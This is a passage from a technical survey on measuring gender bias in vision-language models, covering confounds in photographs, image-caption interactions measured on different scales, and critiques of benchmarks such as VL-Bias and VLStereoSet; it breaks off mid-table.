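The control doesn't solve the problem of the missing image, because the caption-only model always runs on the kind of input it was trained on, while VL-BERT has never processed a caption without an image. Training VL-BERT with the images removed from a random share of its captions would make the comparison fairer.

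## Changing the person in the image

The visual-context score uses photographs of women and men with a neutral caption, such as "The person is carrying a [MASK]". The caption never contradicts the photograph, but swapping the photograph changes the person's size, clothes and surroundings as well as their gender, and any of these can affect the probability that the model fills the blank with "purse".

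### How photographs of men and women differ

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured these differences in COCO. They removed information from each photograph and trained classifiers to predict from what remained whether the person was labeled male or female. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random photograph of a woman a higher "female" score than a random photograph of a man; guessing gives 50%.

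| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects in the photograph | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The photograph with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of points on the person's body | 64.8% |
| A rectangle with the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

Several of these differences could affect a test with purses. On average, people with a female label filled 18% of the picture and those with a male label 13%. If purses differ in the same proportion, a purse fills about 1.4 times as much of the picture in photographs of women and is easier to recognise. The men were more often in motion, for example playing a sport, while the women more often stood still. Ties were associated with a male label and handbags with a female one, so a man with a purse may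 also be wearing a tie, which could make "briefcase" more probable. Skin tone may differ too, as Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour helps predict the label partly because many photographs of women show light-skinned people close up.

Clothing is a harder case because people partly express gender through it. A model might give "purse" a higher probability when the person wears a dress than when they wear trousers, and the tester has to decide in advance whether to count that difference as a gender association or as a separate influence.

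Searching for photographs online adds another difference, because the search engine's ranking determines which ones the tester sees first. The top results for people with purses might be fashion shoots for men and ordinary street scenes for women.

Using equal numbers of men and women does not solve the problem, because they can still appear in different scenes, which makes an unbiased system look biased. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha et al., 2023) showed this with a system that could not be biased. It searched COCO by counting the words that two captions shared, after the researchers had replaced every gendered word with a neutral one. For each search, they divided each gender's share of the top 25 results by its share of the whole collection and took the log of the higher ratio. With equal numbers of men and women in the collection, the word-counting system scored 0.25, about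 the same as CLIP at 0.24, while a random ranking scored 0.14.

### How much these differences affect a bias score

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) altered photographs from four benchmarks without changing the apparent gender of the people in them. They blurred backgrounds, blacked out objects, or shifted colours or brightness, then measured each model's bias again. For models that generate text, the bias score was the difference between how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?"

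Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a newer relative of LLaVA-1.5, by 20% on average, and the score of one version of CLIP by 17%. Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO photographs by 166%. Brightness differed little between pictures of men and women in three of the four benchmarks, and changing it mostly moved the scores of these text-generating models by less than 10%. This makes it less likely that the larger effects came merely from editing the pictures.

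The percentages are large partly because the original scores were small. Hirota and colleagues left out only scores below 0.005, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would count as a 100% increase. But the changes were large enough to affect comparisons between models. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects.

They recommend reporting how sensitive each bias score is to such edits. In their example, a model with a score of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%. This is doubtful, because even if the first score fell by 10% and the second rose by 50%, both would be 0.045. Reporting the scores before and after each edit is clearer than combining them into one number. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the tester can blur the background and cover other objects but must leave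 the purse visible.

Individual faces also matter. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) measured how well CLIP matched artificial faces to words such as "friendly". The faces differed in one feature at a time. An image generator had made a man and a woman of each of three races from each of 100 starting faces, and had then varied their age, smile, lighting and head position.

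Switching to a different face from the same group changed CLIP's scores more than changing the gender, race or age of one face did. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about the same effect as age. A smile is more relevant to "friendly" than to "purse", but because scores vary so much between individual faces, a test with only six photographs per gender could mistake that variation for gender bias.

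### Errors by the object detector

In models that use regions, the object detector may miss the purse or detect it with too little confidence to pass it on. The model must then fill in the blank mostly from the person and the setting. If this happened more often with men, the bias score would show a female association even if the model had none. The detector can also misclassify a woman with short hair as a man, and the model would then receive a region that resembles a man.

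The available measurements are about finding people, not purses. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, tested two common detectors on photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each person. They counted a person as found if the detector's box overlapped the annotators' box by at least 50%, or by at least 75% under a stricter standard:

| People in the photographs | Found, 50% overlap | Found, 75% overlap |
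|---|---|---|
| More stereotypically male appearance | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| More stereotypically female appearance | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| Lightest skin tone | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| Darkest skin tone | 96.5% | 80.4% |

The gender rows come from one detector and the skin-tone rows from the other. Both detectors rarely missed a person entirely, but their boxes fitted women and people with darker skin less well, which could cut off the hand holding the purse.

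Studies of pedestrian detectors also give more reason to worry about age and skin tone than about gender. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors on four datasets. In the two datasets recorded only by day, one of the 16 results showed a significant gender difference, about as many as chance would produce. But in 30 of the 32 results across all four datasets, the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors performed differently on pedestrians with lighter and darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the difference. Pedestrians usually appear smaller and further away than people in photographs of purses, so the error rates themselves do not apply to those photographs.

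A tester can check for this problem by recording whether one of the regions covers the object in each photograph. If the detector finds 95% of the women's purses and 80% of the men's, the tester should repeat the analysis with only the photographs where the detector found the purse.

### Whether the model uses the image

A model that doesn't use the photograph gives "purse" the same probability whether the photograph shows a man or a woman, so its visual bias score is zero. The tester therefore has to show that the model's predictions depend on the picture before interpreting a low score as a lack of bias.

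Malik and Johansson designed such a check for *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*. They took 109 objects with a typical colour, such as tomatoes, and found one photograph of each in that colour and one in another. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The color of this tomato is [MASK]". They also replaced the photograph with a black image and counted how often the model still named the typical colour:

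| Model | Correct, typical colour | Correct, unusual colour | Typical colour named, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| LXMERT | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| FLAVA | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

LXMERT did about as well as FLAVA on objects with typical colours, but it correctly named the colour of only 11% of objects with unusual colours. For 76% of objects, it gave the same answer to both photographs, so most of its correct answers did not require the picture. VisualBERT did no better than always naming the most common colour, which would score 0.25.

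LXMERT did use the picture to some extent when the sentence gave no strong clue. For another 19 objects with no typical colour, such as cars, it named the right colour 47% of the time.

Malik and Johansson's gender test has 50 sentences, of which 19 describe stereotypically male activities or jobs, 21 stereotypically female ones and 10 neutral activities such as reading. Each sentence comes with one photograph of a man and one of a woman, for which they took the first search result that an annotator accepted. The gap is where the gendered word would go, as in "My therapist is very good, [MASK] helped me get myself together". They looked up the probabilities of six male and six female words, including "he", "man", "she" and "woman", and counted a prediction as male if the most probable of the twelve was male. These are the shares of male predictions:

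| Model | Sentences | Image of a man | Image of a woman | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | male stereotype | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| VisualBERT | female stereotype | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| VisualBERT | neutral | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| LXMERT | male stereotype | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| LXMERT | female stereotype | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| LXMERT | neutral | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| FLAVA | male stereotype | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
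| FLAVA | female stereotype | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| FLAVA | neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A model that always matched the gender of the person in the picture would score 1 with a man and 0 with a woman. FLAVA comes closest, choosing a male word for 42 of the men and 11 of the women over all 50 sentences. LXMERT chose a male word for 45 men and 33 women. VisualBERT did so for 38 men and 41 women, so its predictions show no sign that it recognised gender in the photographs.

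FLAVA relied on stereotypes mainly when the image gave it no information. With an all-black image, it filled the blank with a male word in 84% of the stereotypically male sentences and 33% of the stereotypically female ones. With a photograph of a man, the shares were 84% and 81%.

VisualBERT and LXMERT chose male words for most stereotypically female sentences even when the image was black, which surprised Malik and Johansson. A general bias towards "he", like BERT's, could explain this, because the test does not correct for each word's baseline probability.

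Some of these differences are based on very few sentences. For the 21 stereotypically female sentences, LXMERT's shares of 0.95 and 0.76 correspond to 20 and 16 sentences. Even if only four predictions changed, all from male to female, chance would make all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight. LXMERT's difference over all 50 sentences is statistically significant, but each sentence has only one photograph per gender and one wording.

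Because this test hides the gendered word, it measures whether a model recognises the person's gender, not whether it associates "purse" with women. It is mainly useful here for identifying models for which the purse test would be meaningless. A good result on colours doesn't show that the purse test is meaningful, since a model could recognise colours but not gender.

The same problem affected a study of offensive completions. Ruggeri and Nozza (2023), in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models*, combined close-up photographs of faces with neutral sentences such as "Somebody dreams of being a [MASK]". They used 2,500 combinations of a sentence and a face, with equal numbers for each combination of gender, age group and ethnicity. They then calculated what percentage of each model's most probable words appeared in a dictionary of hurtful words:

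| Model | Top 5 words | Top 10 words | Top 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 5.34% | 4.86% | 4.51% |
| VisualBERT | 4.28% | 3.24% | 2.70% |

VisualBERT produced hurtful words less often, and at nearly the same rate for men (2.70%) and women (2.69%), but its words hardly changed from one photograph to the next. Ruggeri and Nozza measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. VisualBERT's lists were more alike than ViLT's, and after reading them, Ruggeri and Nozza concluded that this lack of variety explained its lower rates. It probably also explains why the rates for men and women were so close.

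ViLT's rates were 4.36% for men and 4.67% for women. These appear to be based on the top 20 words, which gives 25,000 words per gender. Even if every word were an independent observation, the difference would be 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

Ruggeri and Nozza also suggest that showing people in pictures leads to more hurtful words than naming them in text. They write that BERT's rate of hurtful words in the top 10 is just over half of VisualBERT's, but the rates are 2.67% and 3.24%, which makes BERT's 82% of VisualBERT's. BERT's sentences also named the person's gender, so the two tests differed in wording as well as in model.

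Before comparing men and women, a tester should check that "purse" becomes more probable when a photograph of a briefcase is replaced with one of a purse. If it does not, the setup may be at fault, for example because the image regions come from a different detector than the one used in training.

### Matched photographs

One way to make the comparison fairer is to match each photograph of a woman with one of a man who has the same kind of purse, at a similar size, in a similar setting and pose. This takes a lot of annotation. *FACET*'s annotators labelled skin tone, age group, hair type and lighting, among other things, and the first stage of selection removed about 80% of the candidate photographs. Matches can also be scarce, since 67% of the people in the final collection looked more stereotypically male and only 21% more stereotypically female.

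Matching can control only for recorded differences, and Hirota and colleagues note that features such as colour and background are nearly impossible to annotate completely. Strict matching can also make the sample less typical. For example, matching every man with a purse to a woman with a purse in the same suit and office would exclude most ordinary photographs of women with purses.

A tester could avoid much of this by photographing volunteers in the same room, with the same purse and from the same distance. The volunteers' faces, hair and clothes would still differ, and the result would apply only to that room and that purse.

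### Generated pairs

Image generators can produce two nearly identical pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman. Smith and colleagues cut out the box around the person in a COCO photograph, used an image-editing model to turn the person into a man or a woman, and pasted the result back. They made 16 edits per photograph and used CLIP to keep those that resembled real photographs of the intended gender. Only 3,973 of 11,541 photographs had a usable version for both genders. In the final set, CLIP recognised the intended gender in 95.5% of pictures, up from 83.9% before filtering.

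The bias scores of five CLIP-like models ranged from 0.23 to 0.29 on the original photographs and from 0.22 to 0.24 when the background was held constant. Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the measured bias came from the background. However, holding it constant removed only part of the bias measured in CLIP, whose score fell from 0.27 to 0.23.

This method is less reliable for purses and aprons, because they usually lie inside the box that the editor changes. Smith and colleagues warn that an editor may add pink clothes to a woman or a beard to a man. It could also alter the purse or apron. Changing less of the person might avoid this, but when Smith and colleagues replaced only the face, CLIP recognised the intended gender in just 67.9% of pictures.

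Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, generated entire pictures from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Their generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and refines it step by step, using attention to link each word to parts of the picture. Reusing these links for a caption about a male doctor keeps the layout similar. They made 100 candidate sets of pictures for each group of captions and filtered them in three stages:

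1. CLIP had to find each picture similar enough to its caption and to the other pictures in its set.
2. A classifier removed sexual and other unsuitable content.
3. CLIP had to recognise the intended gender, race or physical characteristic in enough of the pictures.

This left 13,824 of the 312,000 sets, containing 170,832 pictures. Before the third stage, the researchers checked 1,200 pictures by eye. They judged 90.8% correct and could not tell the person's gender in 5.2%. The third stage raised the share of correct pictures to 97.5%.

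The remaining errors affected some groups more than others. Before the third stage, the generator failed to produce a woman in 12% of the pictures that should have shown Middle Eastern women, but it never failed to produce a Middle Eastern man. It also produced no male midwives in the sample examined. The pictures still differed in ways unrelated to the person. For example, prompts for a "football player" produced American football scenes for white, black and Latino people and soccer scenes for the other groups.

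Howard and colleagues used the pictures to test image search, including search with FLAVA, but did not test a mask head. They found that accountants, bankers and engineers looked much the same in formal clothes. This matters little when a search covers one occupation at a time, but a model cannot fill in "accountant" from a picture that could equally show a banker, so a fill-in-the-blank test would need a further check. The third filter may also favour people who look stereotypically male or female, since CLIP recognises them most easily.

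### More photographs

Using more photographs reduces the influence of any single one. To calculate a confidence interval for the bias score, the tester can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of the women's photographs, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original set. Do the same for the men's.
2. Recalculate the bias score from these samples.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

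With matched or generated pairs, the tester should draw whole pairs, so that the features they share still cancel out. The next table shows how much this helps. It assumes that log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1 within each gender and, for pairs, a correlation of 0.8 between the two pictures. Each entry is the smallest ratio between the two genders' typical probabilities that would be significant at the 5% level:

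| Photographs per gender | Unrelated photographs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In this example, 25 pairs are about as informative as 100 unrelated photographs of each gender. The bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are very few photographs, so using it does not make a test with six photographs reliable.

A larger sample doesn't remove differences that affect the whole collection. If a search engine consistently returns larger purses for women, using a thousand photographs gives a very precise estimate of the combined effect of gender and purse size, but can't separate the two.

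The interval is also too narrow if the tester treats related pictures as independent. Hausladen and colleagues' 18,000 pictures come from 100 starting faces, so a bootstrap should draw starting faces, each with all its versions, rather than individual pictures.

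## Changing the image and the caption together

To measure how the gender in an image and the gender in its caption combine to influence a model, a tester needs a two-by-two design, which gives the model all four combinations of a male or female image with a male or female word. A fill-in-the-blank test that varies only the gendered word while the photograph stays the same, or only the photograph while the caption stays neutral, doesn't show this combined effect.

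### Why matching pairs are not enough

Suppose a tester uses only captions that match their pictures. "Purse" gets a probability of 0.40 for a woman and 0.02 for a man, so the model clearly associates purses with women. But three very different models could give these two numbers:

| Image | Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | "woman" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| woman | "man" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
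| man | "woman" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| man | "man" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Model A responds only to the word, model B only to the image, and model C to both. Their results differ only in the two middle rows, where the image and the word conflict.

For model C, the probability of "purse" in the bottom row is 0.02. Changing only the image raises it to 0.10 (a factor of 5), changing only the word raises it to 0.20 (a factor of 10), and changing both raises it to 0.40 (a factor of 20).

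### Whether biases compound depends on the scale

Srinivasan and Bisk wrote in the full title of their study that biases "compound" in vision-and-language models, which suggests that the joint effect of image and caption is larger than the sum of their separate effects. They found that both sources matter but did not report a joint effect. They could have calculated one, because their language-context score required running each of the twelve photographs with "man", "woman" and "person", which covers all four combinations of image gender and caption gender.

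For model C, the answer depends on how the tester measures an effect:

| Scale | Image alone | Word alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Square root of probability | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Log odds, ln [p / (1 − p)] | 1.69 | 2.51 | 4.20 | 3.49 |
| Log probability | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 3.00 |

Changing the image and the caption together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, when the effects are measured in probabilities. The joint effect is much smaller than the sum when measured in log probabilities, and almost equal to it when measured in square roots of probabilities.

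Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978) raised it in *On interpretation of interactions* for experiments that measure the probability of a response. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate it in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100 km drive. Increasing the speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

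An interaction is the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if it disappears on another scale that keeps the values in the same order. Model C's interaction is removable because "woman" raises the probability of "purse" with either image, and the woman's image raises it with either word. If "woman" raised the probability with the woman's image but lowered it with the man's, no order-preserving change of scale could remove the interaction.

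When the image and the word both have an effect, they always interact in probabilities, in logs or in both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes for medical studies. Suppose the image alone multiplies the probability by a and the word alone multiplies it by b. Together they would multiply it by a + b − 1 if their effects added in probabilities, and by ab if their effects added in logs. These factors differ by (a − 1)(b − 1), which is zero only if the image or the word has no effect.

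If one cue alone multiplies the probability by 5 and the other by 10, adding their effects predicts a joint factor of 14 in probabilities and 50 in logs. A joint factor between these, such as model C's 20, counts as compounding in probabilities but not in logs. In this example, the joint effect can't exceed the sum in logs, because a factor of 50 would raise the probability from 0.02 to 1. When both cues raise the probability, compounding in logs is the stricter standard because it implies compounding in probabilities too.

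The result also depends on the starting point. If we start from the image of the woman and the word "woman", changing the image lowers the probability by 0.20, changing the word lowers it by 0.30, and changing both lowers it by 0.38. The joint effect is now smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 0.50, although the four probabilities are the same as before. The comparison in logs also reverses, because the joint fall of 3.00 is now larger than the sum of the separate falls, 2.08.

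This reversal affects how to read *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which studied GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a list of names. The paper measured how much GLIP's false detections differed between photographs of men and women. On COCO photographs, covering the people reduced this bias by 33%, and replacing gendered words with "person" reduced it by 15%. Combining the interventions reduced it by more than either alone but by less than the sum. This is consistent with compounding because the interventions removed cues. By the same arithmetic as in the "purse" example, adding the cues back would give a joint effect larger than the sum.

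A tester can avoid the confusion by reporting the interaction with its sign:

I = f(woman, "woman") − f(woman, "man") − f(man, "woman") + f(man, "man"),

where f is the probability or its logarithm, and each bracket gives the image and then the word. For model C, I is +0.12 in probabilities and −0.92 in logs, whichever combination the tester starts from.

Logs match the association scores, while probabilities show how often the model would fill in the word. But probabilities can hide differences when they are close to 0 or 1. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the gendered word in yes-or-no questions about a photograph and replaced the activity of one layer of the model at a time. Every layer appeared to have the same effect on the probability of "yes", and the differences between layers were visible only in the scores before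 softmax.

*The Binding Effect* (2026), a study of gender cues in instructions for synthetic speech, reports interactions in log odds, which is another option here. It counts an interaction as at least moderate only if it is statistically significant and its deviation exceeds 1.0. Model C's deviation of −0.71 would not meet that threshold.

A model that can combine image and text may still show no interaction between them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, extended the two-by-two comparison to hundreds of images and texts. To remove any interactions, they ran a model on every pairing, including mismatched ones, and replaced each score with the average for its text plus the average for its image, minus the overall average. This cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set of questions about images. But on many of seven other tasks,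 such as classifying social media posts, it made little or no difference to the models they tested.

### What a conflicting input means

Conflicting inputs separate the effects of the image and the word, but they are hard to interpret. For example, a photograph of a woman with a purse might be paired with the caption "The man is carrying a [MASK]". The man could be someone outside the frame. The purse would then not be evidence of what he is carrying, and a lower probability for "purse" would be reasonable rather than biased. The caption could also belong to a different picture, or the person in the photograph could be a man whom annotators took for a woman.

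Newer models can detect such conflicts. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four generative models pairs such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", then asked what was in the picture or the caption. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors, and those trained on the final layers predicted almost perfectly whether image and caption agreed.

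The models still often answered from the wrong source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to name what was in the picture even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL made the opposite mistake on two sets of small images, but handled both kinds of question about equally well on the other three sets. So a tester can't assume that a model will favour the picture, or that a preference found on one set of images will hold on another.

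A general reaction to conflict can look exactly like compounding. Suppose the image and the word each multiply the probability of "purse" by a fixed factor, but any conflict between them halves that probability. Because two of the four combinations conflict, the interaction in log probability is 2 ln 2 = 1.39. The tester would conclude that the biases compound, although the model has only become less certain that the visible object belongs to the person in the caption.

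Neutral objects can help distinguish the two explanations. If a conflict also halves the probability of "box" in photographs of people with boxes, "box" will have an interaction of 1.39 too. Subtracting the average interaction of several neutral objects from that of "purse" leaves the part specific to purses.

The language-context score is less vulnerable to this problem if the tester uses equal numbers of photographs of men and women, as Srinivasan and Bisk did. If every conflict between image and caption halves the probability of "purse", its measured association with "woman" is ln 2 too high for photographs of women and ln 2 too low for photographs of men, so the errors cancel in the average. With photographs of women only, the full error would remain.

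Choosing photographs with only one person also helps. When a picture shows two people of different perceived gender, a caption about "the man" can be correct, but the model may not connect the phrase to the right person. Hall and colleagues found that models were close to random at matching pronouns to people in such pictures. Writing "The man in the photo" instead of "The man" at least makes clear that the caption refers to someone in the picture.

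### Changing the image by a few pixel values

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of changing the image, the word, and both together. Their dataset, VL-Bias, contains about 24,000 images of people from the web and existing collections such as COCO, with 13,000 for 52 activities and 11,000 for 13 occupations. They used four templates to write captions for each image.

To avoid comparing photographs with different backgrounds, they altered each photograph slightly instead of replacing it. For a woman who is shopping, the method works as follows:

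1. Give the model the photograph and "The woman is [MASK]", and record the probability of "shopping".
2. Give it the same photograph with "a [MASK] is in the picture". Search for small changes to the pixel values that make the model predict "man" in the gap.
3. Record the probability of "shopping" for the altered image with "woman", for the original image with "man", and for the altered image with "man".

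A human viewer still sees a woman in the altered photograph, but the model's prediction of her gender has changed. Each photograph therefore provides all four combinations of image and caption, starting from the original pair, in which the two match.

Zhang and colleagues then divide the change in the probability of the activity by the change in gender:

bias = [ p(T | after) − p(T | before) ] / [ p(B | after) − p(B | before) ],

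where T is the activity or occupation and B is the original gender. When only the caption changes, B goes from 1 to 0. When only the image changes, the model's answers to "a [MASK] is in the picture" supply the two values. When both change, the formula uses the average of the caption's and the image's values.

In a made-up example, the altered image lowers the probability of "shopping" from 0.30 to 0.22 and that of "woman" from 0.90 to 0.10. The bias is the ratio of these changes, −0.08/−0.80 = 0.10, or 10%. A positive value means the model associates the activity more with the person's original gender. When averaging over many photographs, Zhang and colleagues adjust the signs so that a positive value means an association with men.

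### Whether only gender changes

Zhang and colleagues argue that their method changes only the model's prediction of gender. The pixels hardly change, but the model's other predictions may change with it.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, found such side effects in networks that label photographs of faces. They made small pixel changes to reverse one label, then checked whether the other 39 changed. In a single network that predicted all 40 labels, changes aimed at "goatee", "mustache" or "sideburns" also reversed "no beard" more than 70% of the time. In one example, removing "wearing lipstick" also removed "heavy makeup" and "attractive". Labels with no obvious connection to the targeted one mostly stayed the same.

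A vision-and-language model makes all its predictions with one network. If it recognises women partly by their dresses or handbags, a change that switches its prediction from "woman" to "man" may also weaken its evidence for those items. The tester would then measure the combined effects of gender, clothing and objects, much as with two different photographs.

Zhang and colleagues call the altered images counterfactuals, versions of the same scene with a different gender. They could also be called adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), both come from the same optimisation problem. The mathematics alone therefore can't establish that the new image represents a man.

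Two checks would make the method more convincing. The tester could make equally small changes that target something unrelated to gender, such as the colour of a wall, and measure how much the probability of "shopping" changes. The tester could also have the model complete "a [MASK] is in the picture" before and after the gender change. If "handbag" becomes less probable, the change affected more than gender.

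### The joint and separate scores

The main results are averages over the four templates. Each score is an average of absolute values, in percentage points:

| Model | Test | Both changed | Image only | Word only | Sum of separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | activities | 10.56 | 7.93 | 4.68 | 12.61 |
| ALBEF | occupations | 13.12 | 9.04 | 3.15 | 12.19 |
| TCL | activities | 7.74 | 6.10 | 3.55 | 9.65 |
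| TCL | occupations | 11.75 | 8.79 | 4.84 | 13.63 |
| ViLT | activities | 10.99 | 10.37 | 2.17 | 12.54 |
| ViLT | occupations | 14.31 | 16.84 | 4.02 | 20.86 |

TCL's 4.84 appears to be a mistake, since its scores for the four templates average 4.39.

In all three models, changing the image had a larger effect than changing the word in the caption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images contain more information than captions, so the models learn more associations from them. But the comparison is not quite fair, because an algorithm searched for the most effective change to the image, while the caption changed by a single word.

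The joint score is lower than the sum of the separate scores in five of the six rows, which seems to show that the biases do not compound. However, averages of absolute values can't be added in this way. In this invented example, the effects of image and word add up exactly for each activity:

| Activity | Image only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Skating | +10 | −5 | +5 |
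| Average absolute value | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The separate averages add up to 15, but the joint average is 10, because the image and the word push "skating" in opposite directions. This could explain why ViLT's joint score for occupations is lower than its score for the image alone. At least for activities, ViLT's image and word biases often pointed in opposite directions.

Noise also inflates averages of absolute values, and adding two such scores adds the noise of both. When Weng and colleagues split COCO photographs of men into two random halves and compared them, their bias measure was 0.28. The same test on photographs of women gave 0.36, and comparing men with women gave 1.43.

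Because the scores have different denominators, the joint score can also differ from the sum of the separate scores even when the effects themselves add up. Suppose changing the image lowers the probability of "shopping" by 0.08, changing the word lowers it by 0.05, and changing both lowers it by 0.13. If the altered image lowers the model's probability of "woman" only from 0.70 to 0.30, the image score is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20 and the word score is 0.05, which sum to 0.25. The joint score is 0.13/0.70 = 0.19.

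Even signed scores with equal denominators would not be enough to tell whether the image and caption interact, because the dataset contains both men and women. Photographs of women start from one matching combination of image and caption, and photographs of men start from the other. In model C, changing the image has an effect of 0.20 from one starting combination and 0.08 from the other, for an average of 0.14. Changing the word has an average effect of 0.24. These averages add up to 0.38, which is exactly the joint effect, and they would add up to the joint effect for any four probabilities. The interaction therefore disappears from the averages if it is equally strong in photographs of men and women and there are equal numbers of each.

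The table therefore can't show whether the biases compound in these models. But Zhang and colleagues needed all four probabilities for each photograph, so the interaction could be calculated from the same experiment.

### Templates and human stereotypes

The wording of the caption changed the scores considerably. For ViLT on activities, the image score was 6.52 with "The woman is [MASK]" and 14.38 with "A woman who is [MASK]". For ALBEF on occupations, the word score ranged from 1.69 to 6.46.

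The highest of those ALBEF scores came from "The woman in the photo is [MASK]". Adding "in the photo" to the sentence raised the word score in ALBEF and TCL for both activities and occupations. It should have lowered the score if the word mattered mainly because the models treated "the man" as someone outside the photo. But adding "A photo of" to the shorter phrase did lower the score in three of those four cases, so the evidence is mixed.

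For the 19 activities with a widely agreed gender stereotype, the joint biases mostly matched that stereotype. In ALBEF, the image and the word nearly always pushed an activity towards the same gender, and both matched the stereotype for 84% of activities, probably 16 of the 19. Guessing one gender at random for each activity would match 16 or more only about once in 450 attempts.

The two biases disagreed far more often in ViLT than in ALBEF. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALBEF's consistency to a training task that brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and starting weights, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

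### Training a model to give the same answer

Zhang and colleagues also used the altered pairs to reduce bias. Their method, FairVLP, trains a model to predict similar words for an original pair and for the version with the gender changed in both image and caption. In a version of ALBEF trained on COCO, FairVLP cut the joint score from 13.02 to 6.97 for activities and from 14.84 to 7.74 for occupations. The model still matched images with captions about as well as before.

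Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. FairVLP trained the model on the same kind of pixel changes that the test used, so the model may partly have become less sensitive to those changes. Testing it on ordinary photographs of men and women would show whether its associations had weakened too.

### Choosing between captions

*VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) tries to separate the two sources in a different way, using 1,028 images collected for sentences from StereoSet, 486 of them about gender. Each image comes with three captions, such as "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi". The model chooses the caption that fits the image best. The test needs only a matching score, not a masked word, so it also works for CLIP.

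The bias score is how often the model chooses the stereotypical caption for an image that contradicts the stereotype. Random choice would give 33%. On the gender images, scores ranged from 35% for FLAVA to 54% for VisualBERT, with ALBEF at 38% and CLIP at 49%.

These errors are not necessarily due to gender. An image of a rude sister may be hard to recognise as rude, and "caring" might win for a brother as well. To find out how much came from the caption and how much from the image, Zhou and colleagues replaced "sister" with "sibling" and then replaced the image with a white one. If p is the probability of choosing the stereotypical caption over the anti-stereotypical one, their two scores are

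language shift = ln [ p("sister", image) / p("sibling", image) ]

vision shift = ln [ p("sibling", image) / p("sibling", white image) ].

A positive language shift means the word "sister" made the stereotype more likely. A positive vision shift means the image made it more likely even with a neutral caption.

The two shifts always add up to the total change from "sibling" with a white image to "sister" with the real one, so they can't show whether the image and the word interact. The split also depends on which changes first. In model C, when the image changes first, it accounts for 1.61 of the total 3.00 and the word accounts for 1.39. When the word changes first, it accounts for 2.30 and the image for only 0.69.

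The white image removes the sister's rude behaviour along with her gender, so the vision shift does not measure gender alone. A white image is not neutral either. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared ordinary, blank and missing images in several newer models. Removing the image mostly preserved the direction of the biases, but a blank image made one measure favour men in every model, reversing its direction in four.

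Both shifts were positive for most of the images that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and they concluded that both sources of bias exist. But they included only gender images for which CLIP or ALBEF had already chosen the stereotype. This selection alone can make the shifts positive. Here are four invented images for which "sister" has no effect on average:

| Image | p with "sister" | p with "sibling" | Language shift |
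|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
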